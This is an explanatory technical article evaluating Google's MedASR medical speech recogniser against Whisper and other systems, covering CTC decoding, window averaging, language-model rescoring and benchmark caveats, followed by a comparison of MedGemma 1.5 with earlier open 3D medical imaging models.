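Drug names and anatomical terms are rare in everyday speech, so speech recognisers tend to replace them with more common words that sound similar. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) checked 217 notes from two US hospital groups against the recordings. Even commercial medical software had turned "lamotrigine", an epilepsy drug, into "layman will try". A reader would notice that mistake, but might not notice that "Rapamune 4 mg", a drug that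 prevents organ rejection, had become "Verapamil 4 mg", a drug that lowers blood pressure.

Wu and colleagues also blame the fast pace of clinical speech. The dictations that Zhou and colleagues studied averaged 88 words a minute, which is slower than ordinary conversation. But that average includes pauses, and doctors may speak much faster between them.

Doctors also dictate their formatting. When a doctor says "comparison colon new line", the software has to insert a punctuation mark and a line break, and distinguish that "colon" from the organ.

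Length is also a problem, because Whisper can process only 30 seconds of audio at a time. The dictations in the hospital study lasted almost six minutes on average, and the longest took more than 31 minutes.

### Drift and repetition

Whisper transcribes a long recording by moving a 30-second window along it. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, the decoder predicts timestamps along with the words, and these determine where the next window starts. Suppose a sentence ends at 24 seconds but the decoder marks the end at 27. The next window then starts three seconds late, and anything the doctor said in between is lost. If the timestamp is too early, some words may appear twice. Bain, Huh and colleagues call this drift in *WhisperX* (2023) and point out that the timing errors can accumulate from one window to the next.

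Wu and colleagues use "drift" more broadly, to include loops in which a model repeats a phrase. They can occur because the decoder bases each token partly on the text it has already written, so a repeated phrase can make another repetition more likely. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a speaker with an Indian accent read a sentence about an unpopular officer and Whisper large-v3 wrote "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of".

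Weak or missing speech also causes transcription errors. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) explains that the decoder then produces whatever text is likely in general. In its tests, Whisper large-v3 produced text for all 1,168 noise clips without speech and all 42 silent clips. A doctor who stops talking to study a scan could create similar conditions.

Whisper's developers built in several workarounds. For example, if a passage compresses unusually well, a sign of repetition, the decoder tries again with more randomness. Together, the workarounds reduced the average word error rate (WER) on seven sets of long recordings from 11.0% to 10.0%.

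### From sound to 25 frames a second

MedASR takes single-channel audio with 16,000 samples a second. Every 10 milliseconds, it measures the energy in 128 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond stretch of sound. Two convolutions, which combine neighbouring measurements, each halve the rate, leaving one frame of combined measurements every 40 milliseconds.

The frames pass through a Conformer, an encoder designed for speech. Its 17 layers combine attention across all the frames in the window with convolution across neighbouring ones. For each frame, the model then outputs a probability for each of 512 tokens. Most tokens are short pieces of words, so a long term such as "cholecystectomy" is split into several.

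The small vocabulary keeps the output layer small. The encoder represents each frame with 512 numbers, so the output layer needs about 262,000 parameters. With Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, it would need 134 million, more than the 105 million in all of MedASR.

### Connectionist temporal classification

A transcript gives the words in a recording but not when the doctor said them. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) trains a model without those times. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains the method in detail.

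CTC adds a "blank", written "–" here, to the possible outputs. The model outputs one token or blank per frame, and a fixed rule turns this series, called a path, into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. For example, the path "n n – o" becomes "no". A double letter needs a blank between the two letters, so "c e l – l" becomes "cell" but "c e l l" becomes "cel".

For a toy example, suppose a recording of the word "no" has only three frames, and the model gives these probabilities:

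| Frame | n | o | – |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Five paths collapse to "no". The probability of each is the product of its three entries.

| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| n – o | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.224 |
| n n o | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.168 |
| n o o | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.168 |
| – n o | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.048 |
| n o – | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.021 |
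| Total | | 0.629 |

The model therefore gives "no" a probability of about 63%, although no single path has more than 22%. Training raises the total and doesn't require any particular path. The loss that it minimises is

$$L_{\text{CTC}} = -\ln \sum_{z \in \mathcal{A}(x,y)} P_\theta(z \mid x), \qquad P_\theta(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(z_t \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the audio, $y$ is the correct transcript and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A path $z$ has one entry $z_t$ for each of the $T$ frames, and $\mathcal{A}(x,y)$ is the set of all paths that collapse to $y$. In the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.629$, or about 0.46. It would be zero if the model gave "no" a probability of 100%.

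Real recordings have too many paths to list, around $10^{40}$ for 100 frames and 50 tokens. But many paths have produced the same part of the transcript by the same frame, so an algorithm can add up their probabilities at that point and treat them as one path from then on.

The product in the formula assumes that, given the audio, the output at one frame doesn't depend on the outputs at the others. MedASR can therefore process all the frames in a window at once. It never feeds its own text back in, which removes the main cause of repetition loops, and it can't produce more than 25 tokens per second of audio.

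The same assumption makes spelling harder. Hannun's example is a recording of "triple A", which a transcriber could also write as "AAA". If the first letter is "A", the next should be "A" too, but a CTC model can't take the first letter it chose into account when it chooses the second.

Tests of wav2vec 2.0, an older CTC model, show both effects. Bain and colleagues counted 129 repeated five-word sequences in its transcripts of 11 TED talks and 221 in Whisper's. But wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 19.8%, compared with 10.5% for Whisper. It was trained on a much smaller and less varied dataset than Whisper, so CTC may not be the main reason for the extra errors.

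### Training on audiobooks, then on doctors

Google first trained MedASR on LibriHeavy, a collection of about 50,000 hours of audiobook recordings. Unlike many speech datasets, LibriHeavy keeps capital letters and punctuation, which a doctor's report needs.

Google then fine-tuned the model on dictations by 3,844 speakers in four specialties.

| Specialty | Speakers | Hours | Length exceeded by 1 in 10 (minutes) | Length exceeded by 1 in 100 (minutes) |
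|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 573 | 944 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Family medicine | 831 | 1,131 | 8.8 | 17.3 |
| Internal medicine | 1,185 | 1,402 | 9.6 | 18.2 |
| General and internal medicine | 1,265 | 1,086 | 10.1 | 20.2 |
| All | 3,844 | 4,562 | 7.4 | 15.6 |

Google's model card gives the total as more than 5,000 hours and doesn't explain the difference. It says that most of the speakers grew up in the United States with English as their first language, that more were men than women, and that most used good microphones. The card warns that accuracy may be lower for other speakers and in noisy rooms, and that the training data may lack drugs and procedures from the past ten years.

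Most of these recordings were too long to train on whole. Attention compares every frame with every other, so a 20-second piece with 500 frames has 250,000 pairs, while a ten-minute recording has 225 million. Google therefore limited training pieces to 20 seconds. The transcripts had no timestamps, so Google also had to work out which words belonged to each piece.

To solve this, Wu and colleagues first trained a model only on recordings of up to 36 seconds. They then used it for forced alignment of the full collection. Forced alignment starts from the known transcript and finds the most probable path that collapses to it, which gives an approximate time for every token. They used those times to cut the audio every 20 seconds and pair each piece with its part of the transcript. They trained a new model on the pieces, used it to align everything again, and went through this cycle twice.

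Some cuts fall in the middle of a word, so one piece might end with "pneumo" and the next begin with "thorax". CTC can still learn from these pieces because it uses sequences of tokens and doesn't need whole words.

Google also used a method from *CR-CTC* (2024) to make the model less sensitive to small changes in the sound. The encoder processes two copies of each piece, with different parts of the sound masked at random. Training adds a penalty to the usual CTC loss for differences between the two sets of predictions.

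Fine-tuning seems to have made MedASR much worse at ordinary speech. *medasr: transcribe.cpp GGUF*, a Hugging Face page for an outside developer's conversion of the model, reports a word error rate of 17.9% on LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobooks. The page gives about 5% for a small version of Whisper and attributes the gap to the medical fine-tuning. MedASR's result is surprisingly poor for a model first trained on audiobooks. Formatting differences could explain some of the errors, but a developer who wants to transcribe more than dictation should test MedASR on conversations first.

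### How MedASR joins its windows

MedASR transcribes a long recording in 20-second windows, each starting 18 seconds after the previous one. A ten-minute dictation takes 34 windows. The starting points are fixed in advance, so a mistake in one window can't change where the next one starts, as it can in Whisper. MedASR also carries no text over from one window to the next.

Neighbouring windows overlap by two seconds, so the model makes two sets of predictions for each frame there. It averages them before choosing any text:

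$$\bar P_t = \frac{\sum_k w_{t,k}\, P_{t,k}}{\sum_k w_{t,k}}$$

$P_{t,k}$ is the list of 512 probabilities that window $k$ gives for frame $t$, and $w_{t,k}$ is the weight for that frame's position in the window. The weights follow a Hann curve, a smooth hump that is highest in the middle of the window and falls to zero at both ends. For a frame $\tau$ seconds into a 20-second window, the weight is

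$$w = \sin^2\left(\frac{\pi \tau}{20}\right)$$

For example, a frame 18.5 seconds into a recording lies 1.5 seconds before the end of the first window and half a second after the start of the second. The weights are about 0.054 and 0.006, so the first window counts for 90% of the average. If the model assigns "per", as in "hypertension", a probability of 80% in the first window and 30% in the second, where it has only half a second of earlier sound, the weighted average is 75%. A plain average would be 55%.

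Wu and colleagues compared Hann weights with equal weights on Eye Gaze, a public set of radiologists' dictations about chest X-rays. Hann weights gave fewer errors at every stride they tried, where the stride is the time between the starts of neighbouring windows. The researchers suggest this is because predictions near a window's edge have less context. With an 18-second stride, though, nearly 90% of the frames lie in only one window, so the weights don't affect them.

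The error rate also stayed stable when Wu and colleagues varied the stride. They conclude that their method has eliminated drift and hallucination. The fixed windows rule out the timing errors that build up in Whisper, but the broader claim needs more evidence. They don't count repeated phrases or skipped passages, or compare error rates for short and long recordings, so the method could still miss an occasional sentence even if the average error rate is stable.

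### Live dictation

The same method can produce text while the doctor is still speaking. Wu and colleagues suggest a much shorter stride for this, such as 0.32 seconds. They also put 20 seconds of silence before the recording, so that the first window ends just as the dictation starts. Otherwise the doctor would wait 20 seconds for the first words.

With this stride, about 62 windows cover each frame. The early windows contain almost no sound after the frame, and later ones contain more, so a word on the screen can change for up to 20 seconds. The model also has to process about 56 times as many windows as with the 18-second stride, which is practical only because the model is small.

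Streaming didn't significantly increase errors on most test sets. The exception was Eye Gaze, where the WER rose by 0.3 percentage points from about 6.0%, or one extra error in roughly 330 words. Wu and colleagues think the silence at the start caused the increase.

A developer named Ryan had a similar experience with a separate streaming version for radiology. In the Google forum thread *Provenance of KenLM model included with MedASR*, Ryan reports a WER of 3.5% measured against MedASR's own offline transcript. About one word in 29 differed, though the streaming version may have been correct in some of those cases.

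### What the 6-gram language model adds

Without a language model, MedASR uses greedy decoding, which means it picks the most probable token at each frame and collapses the result. This can produce words that don't exist. reza_razmara, in *Comparison of Whisper vs Medasr*, posted a greedy transcript of a dictated brain MRI report that includes this passage:

> seeing edema around the toumors pushing the midline over about 4 mm left

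Google supplies an optional 6-gram language model that could correct "toumors". It estimates how likely each token is after the five before it, based on how often such sequences occur in its training text. Google staff said in the thread with Ryan that this text consisted of the transcripts of MedASR's training dictations.

To use it, MedASR switches to beam search, which keeps the eight best partial transcripts at each step and extends them. Hannun gives the usual way to score a transcript $Y$ of the audio $X$:

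$$\text{score}(Y) = P(Y \mid X) \times P_{\text{LM}}(Y)^{\alpha} \times L(Y)^{\beta}$$

The first factor comes from the CTC model and the second from the language model. $L(Y)$ is the transcript's length, which offsets the language model's bias toward short texts. Developers tune $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on test recordings.

Suppose the CTC model gives "toumors" a probability of 40% and "tumors" 30%, while the language model gives them one in a million and one in a hundred. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, we take the square root of the language model's probabilities. Ignoring the length factor, "toumors" then scores 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004 and "tumors" scores 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03. The correct spelling scores 75 times higher, even though the CTC model rated it slightly less likely from the audio.

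The table shows MedASR's WER with and without the language model. Wu and colleagues report the same scores as Google's model card when the language model is used, but different scores when it isn't.

| Test set | Greedy, paper (%) | Greedy, model card (%) | With 6-gram model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye Gaze | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Radiology | 5.4 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Family medicine | 6.7 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
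| General and internal medicine | 8.0 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Internal medicine | 9.9 | – | 8.7 |

The language model removes 12% to 15% of the errors according to the paper's figures, and 21% to 30% according to the card's. Google doesn't explain the difference, but the card's greedy scores may come from a simpler way of joining the windows. The language model also reduces errors on Eye Gaze in both sets of figures, even though Eye Gaze comes from outside the collection that supplied the language model's text.

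Five tokens are often only a word or two, so the language model can fix spelling but rarely errors in meaning. In "blood pressure is 190 over 110, consistent with severe hypotension", the last word should be "hypertension", but the blood pressure reading is too far back for the model to use. A larger language model could use the whole sentence. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Greek Medical Dictation* describes a 2025 system of this kind, in which a version of GPT-2 trained on Greek medical text chooses among candidate transcripts from Whisper.

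The language model may also make some errors worse. Google removed identifying details from the training dictations and warns in the model card that MedASR may handle dates poorly as a result. When Ryan dictated "10 January 2026", MedASR returned a tag marking the words as unintelligible. A language model trained on the same transcripts has had few dates to learn from, so it may make dates even less likely to appear in the output. It could also favor an older drug's name over a new one that sounds similar. A hospital can fix this without retraining MedASR by building a replacement language model from its own reports, with the dates and current drug names left in.

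## MedASR: what "82% fewer errors" measures

The 82% is the relative reduction from Whisper large-v3's word error rate (WER) of 28.2% on an internal set of dictations to MedASR's 5.2%:

$$\frac{28.2 - 5.2}{28.2} \approx 0.82$$

In a 300-word dictation, that means about 16 errors instead of 85. The arithmetic is right, but the test audio comes from the same collection as MedASR's training audio, which helps MedASR. On Eye Gaze, the only public test set Google used, the reduction is 58% (an error rate of 5.2% against 12.5%). Outside testers found that MedASR makes far more errors than Whisper on conversations between doctors and patients.

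### The scores by specialty

The table gives the WERs that Wu and colleagues report, as percentages. The last column compares Whisper with MedASR using its language model.

| Test set | MedASR with language model | MedASR without | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whisper large-v3 | Fewer errors than Whisper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye Gaze (public) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 12.5 | 58 |
| Radiology | 4.6 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 82 |
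| Family medicine | 5.8 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 32.5 | 82 |
| General and internal medicine | 6.9 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 33.1 | 79 |
| Internal medicine | 8.7 | 9.9 | 21.3 | 44.5 | 80 |

No row shows the headline error rates of 5.2% and 28.2%. Those figures appear only in the January announcement, where Golden and Mahvar describe the test as covering diverse specialties and speakers. If the test is a mixture of the four private sets, radiology must make up roughly 60% to 80% of the words to produce both figures. The relative reduction in errors is about 80% whatever the mixture, but radiology is MedASR's best specialty, so 5.2% is not typical of every department. Doctors in internal medicine can expect an error rate closer to 9%, even if their recordings resemble Google's.

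### Same collection, different speakers

Wu and colleagues kept about 5% of the speakers, or around 190 people, out of training and tested only on them, so MedASR can't have learned the test voices. But the test recordings probably share equipment, phrasing and transcription habits with the training recordings. Suppose the transcribers always wrote "BP" when a doctor said "blood pressure". MedASR would have learned to do the same, while Whisper would get two errors for writing what the doctor said.

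Results on the two radiology sets suggest that this familiarity matters. The three models that never trained on this collection do much worse on the private set than on Eye Gaze. Whisper's WER doubles from 12.5% to 25.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rises from 5.9% to 10.0%. According to Google's model card, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash goes from 9.3% to 24.4%. MedASR, which did train on the collection, does slightly better on the private set, with a WER of 4.6% compared with 5.2% on Eye Gaze.

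Some of that advantage may be medical skill. The private set probably covers many kinds of scan and includes rarer terms than chest X-ray dictations do, and medical training should help a model recognize those terms. To separate skill from familiarity, someone would have to run the same models on dictations from a different group of hospitals.

Whisper's error rates on the private sets are also surprisingly high. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026) tested a version of Whisper on 100 surgical case reports and found a median WER of 11.7%. Those reports were easier to transcribe than real dictation because one person read them aloud in a controlled setting. The study also used the median, which a few very bad transcripts hardly affect, whereas they can greatly raise a single WER for a whole test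 set.

Whisper does produce such transcripts. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) tested speech recognisers on augmented recordings of breast cancer team meetings, and the three worst WERs for Whisper large-v3 were between 205% and 303%. If one dictation in ten scored 200% and the rest scored 10%, the average for dictations of equal length would be 29%, close to Google's headline figure for Whisper. Google publishes one number per test set, so it is unclear whether Whisper usually gets a quarter of the words wrong or sometimes fails completely. The difference matters because software can detect a page of repeated text much more easily than scattered wrong words.

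### Eye Gaze has one speaker

Eye Gaze avoids the problem of shared training data, but it is a narrow test. *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* (Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) describes how a single radiologist dictated findings on 1,083 chest X-rays into a headset microphone. The cases were split equally between normal X-rays, pneumonia and heart failure. Google used 998 of them. Google's *MedASR Model Card* on Hugging Face describes the recordings as having multiple speakers, which contradicts the dataset's developers.

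MedASR's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on this set, 5.2% against 5.9%, was therefore measured on one person's voice and a fairly small vocabulary. Testing with a different radiologist could easily reverse it. The lead over Whisper is much larger and less likely to depend on the speaker.

The reference transcripts may contain a few errors too. Google's commercial speech-to-text service produced the first drafts, which three team members corrected by hand and the radiologist verified. If they missed a mistake, a model's correct transcription of that word would count as an error.

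### How much the language model helps

The headline MedASR score uses beam search and the 6-gram language model. Whisper had no medical language model or medical training, and according to Google's card it ran with greedy decoding. Google doesn't say whether it used the workarounds that Whisper's developers built for long recordings.

These differences explain little of the gap with Whisper. Even without its language model, MedASR makes 76% to 79% fewer errors than Whisper on the private sets and 52% fewer on Eye Gaze.

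They matter more in the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Eye Gaze, the error rate is 6.0% for MedASR without its language model and 5.9% for Gemini, a difference of one word in a thousand. The model card lists 6.6% for MedASR on the same test, which would put Gemini ahead by seven words in a thousand.

The card's figure is probably higher because Google joined the windows in a simpler way. The Whisper and Gemini scores are identical in the paper and the card, so Google probably didn't change the recordings or the scoring. The card's sample code also cuts the audio into chunks, with no mention of averaging where they overlap. At 90 words a minute, the difference between 6.0% and 6.6% is one extra error for about every six places where two windows meet, which is plausible for a simpler method.

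### What the scoring ignores

Before counting errors, Wu and colleagues cleaned up the transcripts so that rivals would not lose points for using a different format. They removed:

- capital letters and punctuation
- fillers such as "uh", and words marked as unintelligible
- spoken commands such as "new paragraph"
- tags that replaced identifying details.

They also abbreviated units and wrote single-digit numbers as digits. If the reference transcript has "2 mm nodule." and Whisper writes "Two millimeters nodule", both become "2 mm nodule" and Whisper gets no errors, instead of the three it would get without the clean-up.

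This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out some of the work a doctor would have to do, because a transcript with every full stop missing can score a perfect 0%. The tests are also a poor measure of how well MedASR handles dates, a known weakness, because the scoring removes the tags that replaced identifying details.

Omi, which makes software for writing up consultations, reports in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Text Models for Long-Form Medical Dialogue* that two bugs in Whisper's widely used clean-up program had raised WERs by 2% to 3% for every model. Because small choices in the clean-up can change scores, WERs from different studies are only roughly comparable.

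### One word can reverse a finding

WER counts every word equally. If a radiologist dictates "no acute haemorrhage" and the software drops "no", the transcript describes a bleed that isn't there. In a 200-word report, this one error gives a WER of 0.5%. Dropping "the" ten times from the same report gives a WER of 5% but is harmless.

O'Kane and colleagues measured how often this matters. Two reviewers looked for clinically significant errors, defined as those that change the meaning in a way that isn't obvious and could affect the patient's care. For example, Amazon's medical transcriber turned "nodal metastasis" into "no metastases", so a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes appeared not to have spread.

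| System | Median WER (%) | Median WER on clinical terms (%) | Transcripts with a clinically significant error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 30 |
| Heidi Health | 5.4 | 5.7 | 54 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 9.3 | 19.4 | 53 |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 9.3 | 13.1 | 48 |
| Tortus | 11.5 | 19.4 | 62 |
| Whisper | 11.7 | 21.5 | 44 |
| Dragon Medical One | 12.8 | 10.7 | 68 |
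| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 14.9 | 24.0 | 68 |

Heidi Health's WER was less than half of Whisper's, but its transcripts were no safer by this measure. A lower error rate on clinical terms doesn't guarantee safer transcripts either. Dragon Medical One had half of Whisper's error rate on those terms but made 177 clinically significant errors, while Whisper made 77. Many dangerous errors are in numbers, such as a creatinine level of 0.57 that was transcribed as 9.57.

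This test didn't include MedASR, but Heidi Health's WER of 5.4% was close to MedASR's headline 5.2%. More than half of Heidi Health's transcripts, which averaged about 330 words, contained an error that could affect care, so a WER of 5% doesn't mean a doctor can skip checking the text.

The same problem exists in conversations. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to rate the impact of transcription errors in two sets of doctor–patient dialogue. WER and the other standard measures correlated poorly with the clinicians' ratings.

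### Google's safety review

According to the model card, Google had people check 100 MedASR outputs for dangerous errors: wrong drug names, doses and diagnoses, changes in meaning, and mistakes in medical terminology. Google found the results "acceptable" under its internal policies. It doesn't publish how many errors the reviewers found or what would have counted as unacceptable.

A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out rare errors. If 3% of outputs contained a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time. At that 3% rate, a radiology department dictating 200 reports a day would get about six with dangerous mistakes.

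The card says Google also measures a medical WER, which counts only words with a medical context, but it gives no scores. Publishing the scores would help, though O'Kane and colleagues' results show that such a measure can mislead too.

### Tests by outside researchers

MedASR's training data is all in English, and Google warns that accuracy may be lower for speakers unlike the mostly US-raised doctors in it.

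*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) tested MedASR on two public datasets that differ from its training data. One has 543 recordings of accented Indian English with many drug names. The other, PriMock57, has 57 mock consultations with British family doctors, and the test used only the doctors' speech. The table gives WERs in percent, and none of the systems used a language model. Moonshine base and Whisper base.en are small general-purpose models.

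| Model | Accented English, all words | Accented English, medical terms | Consultations, all words | Consultations, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedASR | 17.9 | 18.6 | 42.8 | 24.5 |
| Moonshine base | 22.3 | 30.6 | 20.2 | 25.2 |
| Whisper base.en | 23.0 | 30.8 | 19.1 | 23.4 |

On the accented recordings, MedASR made about 40% fewer errors on medical terms than either rival. This is good evidence that its medical training carries over to unfamiliar speakers. But its overall WER of 17.9% is about two to three times its scores on Google's sets, which fits the warning about accents. Behling didn't include Whisper large-v3, so these results don't directly check the 82% figure.

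On the consultations, MedASR made more than twice as many errors as the small Whisper model. It did about as well as the other models on medical terms, but those make up only 2.7% of the words in PriMock57. Most of its extra errors are therefore in ordinary speech, which is much less common in doctors' dictations.

MedASR did even worse in Omi's test on PriMock57, with a WER of 64.4% compared with 11.9% for Whisper large-v3. It came 41st of 42 models in Omi's ranking, which counts only errors on medical words. Omi attributes the poor result to MedASR's design, which is meant for a single speaker dictating. Omi also ran whole consultations, while Behling used separate utterances by the doctors, which may explain why MedASR did so much worse in Omi's test. MedASR was the fastest model, at 1.2 seconds per consultation on an Apple chip.

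Google seems to have changed its advice on using MedASR for conversations between doctors and patients. According to Slator, Google recommended the model at release for both conversations and dictation, and said the training data included both. Google's developer page now describes the training data as dictations only and recommends the model for dictation, though it still lists transcribing "physician-patient interactions" among the common uses. Developers who want to use MedASR for conversations should fine-tune it on them first.

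There is less outside evidence on dictation, the job MedASR was built for. Ryan reported that MedASR did significantly better than Whisper on radiology dictation. reza_razmara got worse results with MedASR than with Whisper on a brain MRI report, and suspected background noise was the cause. Google's staff suggested adding the language model, which reza_razmara hadn't used. Neither developer published a full comparison.

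### Newer speech models

MedASR now has stronger competitors than Whisper large-v3. In Omi's test, 21 models made fewer errors than Whisper on medical words. Gemini 3 Pro came first, with an error rate of 2.7% to Whisper's 6.0%. Two of the better models have open weights: Microsoft's VibeVoice-ASR, with 9 billion parameters and a 3.2% error rate, and Qwen3-ASR, with 1.7 billion parameters and 4.4%. Both are much larger than MedASR, but a hospital could still run them on its own machines. Omi has a commercial interest in this market, and its test covers only consultations.

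The most demanding recent test of dictation is Appen's *Medical Speech-to-Text Benchmark* (2026). Appen, which sells training data to AI companies, tested seven commercial systems on 90.5 hours of real dictations by doctors. It measured the share of clinical terms, such as drugs and lab values, that each system transcribed in an acceptable form. The best, ElevenLabs Scribe v2, got 83%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe got 81%. All seven wrote "hypernatremia" (too much sodium in the blood) instead of "hyponatremia" (too little).

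Appen didn't test MedASR. About 70% of Appen's recordings came over telephone lines, so testing MedASR on them would show how accurate it is without the good microphones used for its training data. The test would also compare MedASR with current commercial systems on recordings from outside Google's collection.

Companies' claims about their own products are less useful. Deepgram's *Speech-to-text, tuned for medicine* advertises the most accurate speech-to-text for clinical audio, while AssemblyAI publishes a table in which its own system misses 3.2% of medical terms and Deepgram's misses 4.7%. Omi ranked AssemblyAI seventh and Deepgram ninth. Omi also makes a medical model, and *Omi Med STT v1* reports that it has a WER of 8.3% on Omi's own clinical benchmark. The model was trained for consultations, so it may suit developers transcribing conversations, but they should first test it on recordings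 that Omi didn't choose.

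## Other open models for 3D scans, and tests by outside researchers

Two open language models for 3D scans, RadFM and Hulu-Med, came before MedGemma 1.5. Hulu-Med also fits the narrower description Google used when it claimed MedGemma 1.5 was the first. Few outside groups have tested MedGemma 1.5 on CT or MRI, and their results are mixed. In one test it ranked chest CT findings clearly better than chance without any patient history, but it couldn't tell one type of brain MRI from another.

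### Was it the first?

Golden and Mahvar wrote that, to their knowledge, MedGemma 1.5 was the first open multimodal language model that could interpret high-dimensional medical data and still handle general 2D images and text. The Decoder shortened this to the first publicly available language model for 3D CT and MRI. A user can now send a whole series in one prompt, but the image encoder still processes each slice separately, so The Decoder was only partly right that developers no longer had to process a scan slice by slice.

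The table compares MedGemma 1.5 with five earlier open models. For M3D-LaMed, CT-CHAT and Merlin, the date is the year of the first paper.

| Model | What it accepts | Size of a volume | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFM | 2D and 3D radiology images, including CT and MRI | 64 slices of 512 × 512 | About April 2024 or earlier |
| M3D-LaMed | CT volumes | 32 slices of 256 × 256 | 2024 |
| CT-CHAT | Chest CT volumes | 240 slices of 480 × 480 | 2024 |
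| Merlin | Abdominal CT volumes | 160 slices of 224 × 224 | 2024 |
| Hulu-Med | 2D images, CT and MRI volumes, video | Varies (160 slices in the sample code) | 8 October 2025 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 2D images, CT and MRI volumes, pathology slides | Up to 85 slices of 896 × 896 | 13 January 2026 |

RadFM alone disproves The Decoder's version of the claim. *Towards Generalist Foundation Model for Radiology by Leveraging Web-scale 2D&3D Medical Data* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training it on 15.5 million 2D images and 500,000 3D scans. The weights were on Wu's *RadFM* page on Hugging Face by about April 2024. RadFM is a weaker counterexample to Google's own wording, because its developers tested it on tasks with images, which doesn't show how well it handles text alone. M3D-LaMed, CT-CHAT and Merlin work only with CT volumes, so they contradict neither version.

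Hulu-Med does contradict Google's wording. *Hulu-Med* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a single model for medical text, 2D images, 3D volumes and video. According to its Hugging Face page, *Hulu-Med* (2025), the team released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on 8 October 2025, three months before MedGemma 1.5. It came in sizes of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. By 27 November, the team's Hugging Face account, ZJU-AI4H, also offered a 4-billion-parameter version, about the size of MedGemma 1.5.

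Hulu-Med also kept its text abilities. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5% on MedQA and 77.4% on PubMedQA, compared with 69.1% and 67.6% for MedGemma 1.5. Because this version of Hulu-Med is nearly twice as large as MedGemma 1.5 and the two teams used different prompts, the scores don't show which training method is better.

All three teams said their model was the first of its kind. Wu, Zhang and colleagues called RadFM the first foundation model to unify 2D and 3D radiology images, and Jiang and colleagues called Hulu-Med the first medical model to process text, 2D images, 3D volumes and video in one architecture. In April 2026, *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* called Google's model the first open one to combine CT and MRI volumes, whole pathology slides, bounding boxes on X-rays, comparisons over time and better document reading. This may be true, since Hulu-Med's 3D tests used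 scans and not whole pathology slides, but it is a much narrower claim than being first to read 3D scans.

### 3D encoders and slice encoders

RadFM, M3D-LaMed, CT-CHAT and Merlin use 3D encoders, which can combine information from neighbouring slices before the language model receives it. Hulu-Med and MedGemma 1.5 use 2D encoders that process one slice at a time, so the language model has to combine information across slices.

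The main cost of a 3D encoder is memory and computing time. Many encoders use attention, which compares every patch of the image with every other. Suppose a scan has $n$ slices with $p$ patches each. Encoding the slices separately takes $np^2$ comparisons, while encoding them all together takes $(np)^2$:

$$\frac{(np)^2}{np^2} = n$$

At the same level of detail, encoding 85 slices together therefore takes 85 times as many comparisons. Developers of 3D encoders usually avoid this by making the input coarser, compressing the output, or both.

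Some models compress scans severely. Based on the sizes that Myronenko and colleagues give, CT-CHAT reduces a 36 cm cube of the body to 256 tokens, as many as MedGemma uses for one slice. Each token represents about 180 cubic centimetres of tissue on average. Each of Merlin's tokens represents a 4.8 cm cube. NVIDIA's NV-Reason-CT keeps far more detail, with one token for every 1.6 cm cube. M3D-LaMed loses detail earlier, because it shrinks every scan to 32 slices. For a chest CT 34 cm long, that is about one slice per centimetre, compared with one every 4 mm for MedGemma.

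3D encoders built for CT can also work directly with Hounsfield units. NV-Reason-CT limits them to the range −1,000 to 1,000 and divides by 1,000, so it doesn't need MedGemma's three colour windows.

Even with a 3D encoder, the language model may not receive each token's position in the scan. CT-CHAT and Merlin pass on a sequence of tokens without coordinates. NV-Reason-CT attaches each token's depth, height and width coordinates. MedGemma's prompt includes the slice number as text, which gives the language model at least the order of the slices.

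A 2D encoder's big advantage is that it can learn from 2D images, which are much more plentiful than 3D scans. Even RadFM's collection, which its developers assembled partly to add 3D scans, had 31 times as many 2D images as 3D scans. Hulu-Med provides some evidence that training on 2D images also helps with 3D scans. Jiang and colleagues trained one version only on 2D images, and it also did well on 3D scans and video. Adding 3D scans and video to the last stage of training improved the results on 2D images. Unlike Google, they trained the encoder in every stage, so it could adapt to the new material.

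They also found a way to fit in more slices. Hulu-Med first merges each block of four neighbouring tokens in a slice into one. It then compares each token with the one at the same position in the previous slice and drops it if the two are nearly identical. This second step removes about 55% of the tokens. If each slice is 512 by 512 pixels, a scan of 160 slices takes about 18,400 tokens, fewer than the 21,760 that MedGemma 1.5 needs for 85. A faint change between slices could fall below the threshold and disappear, though Jiang and colleagues report very little loss on their 3D tests.

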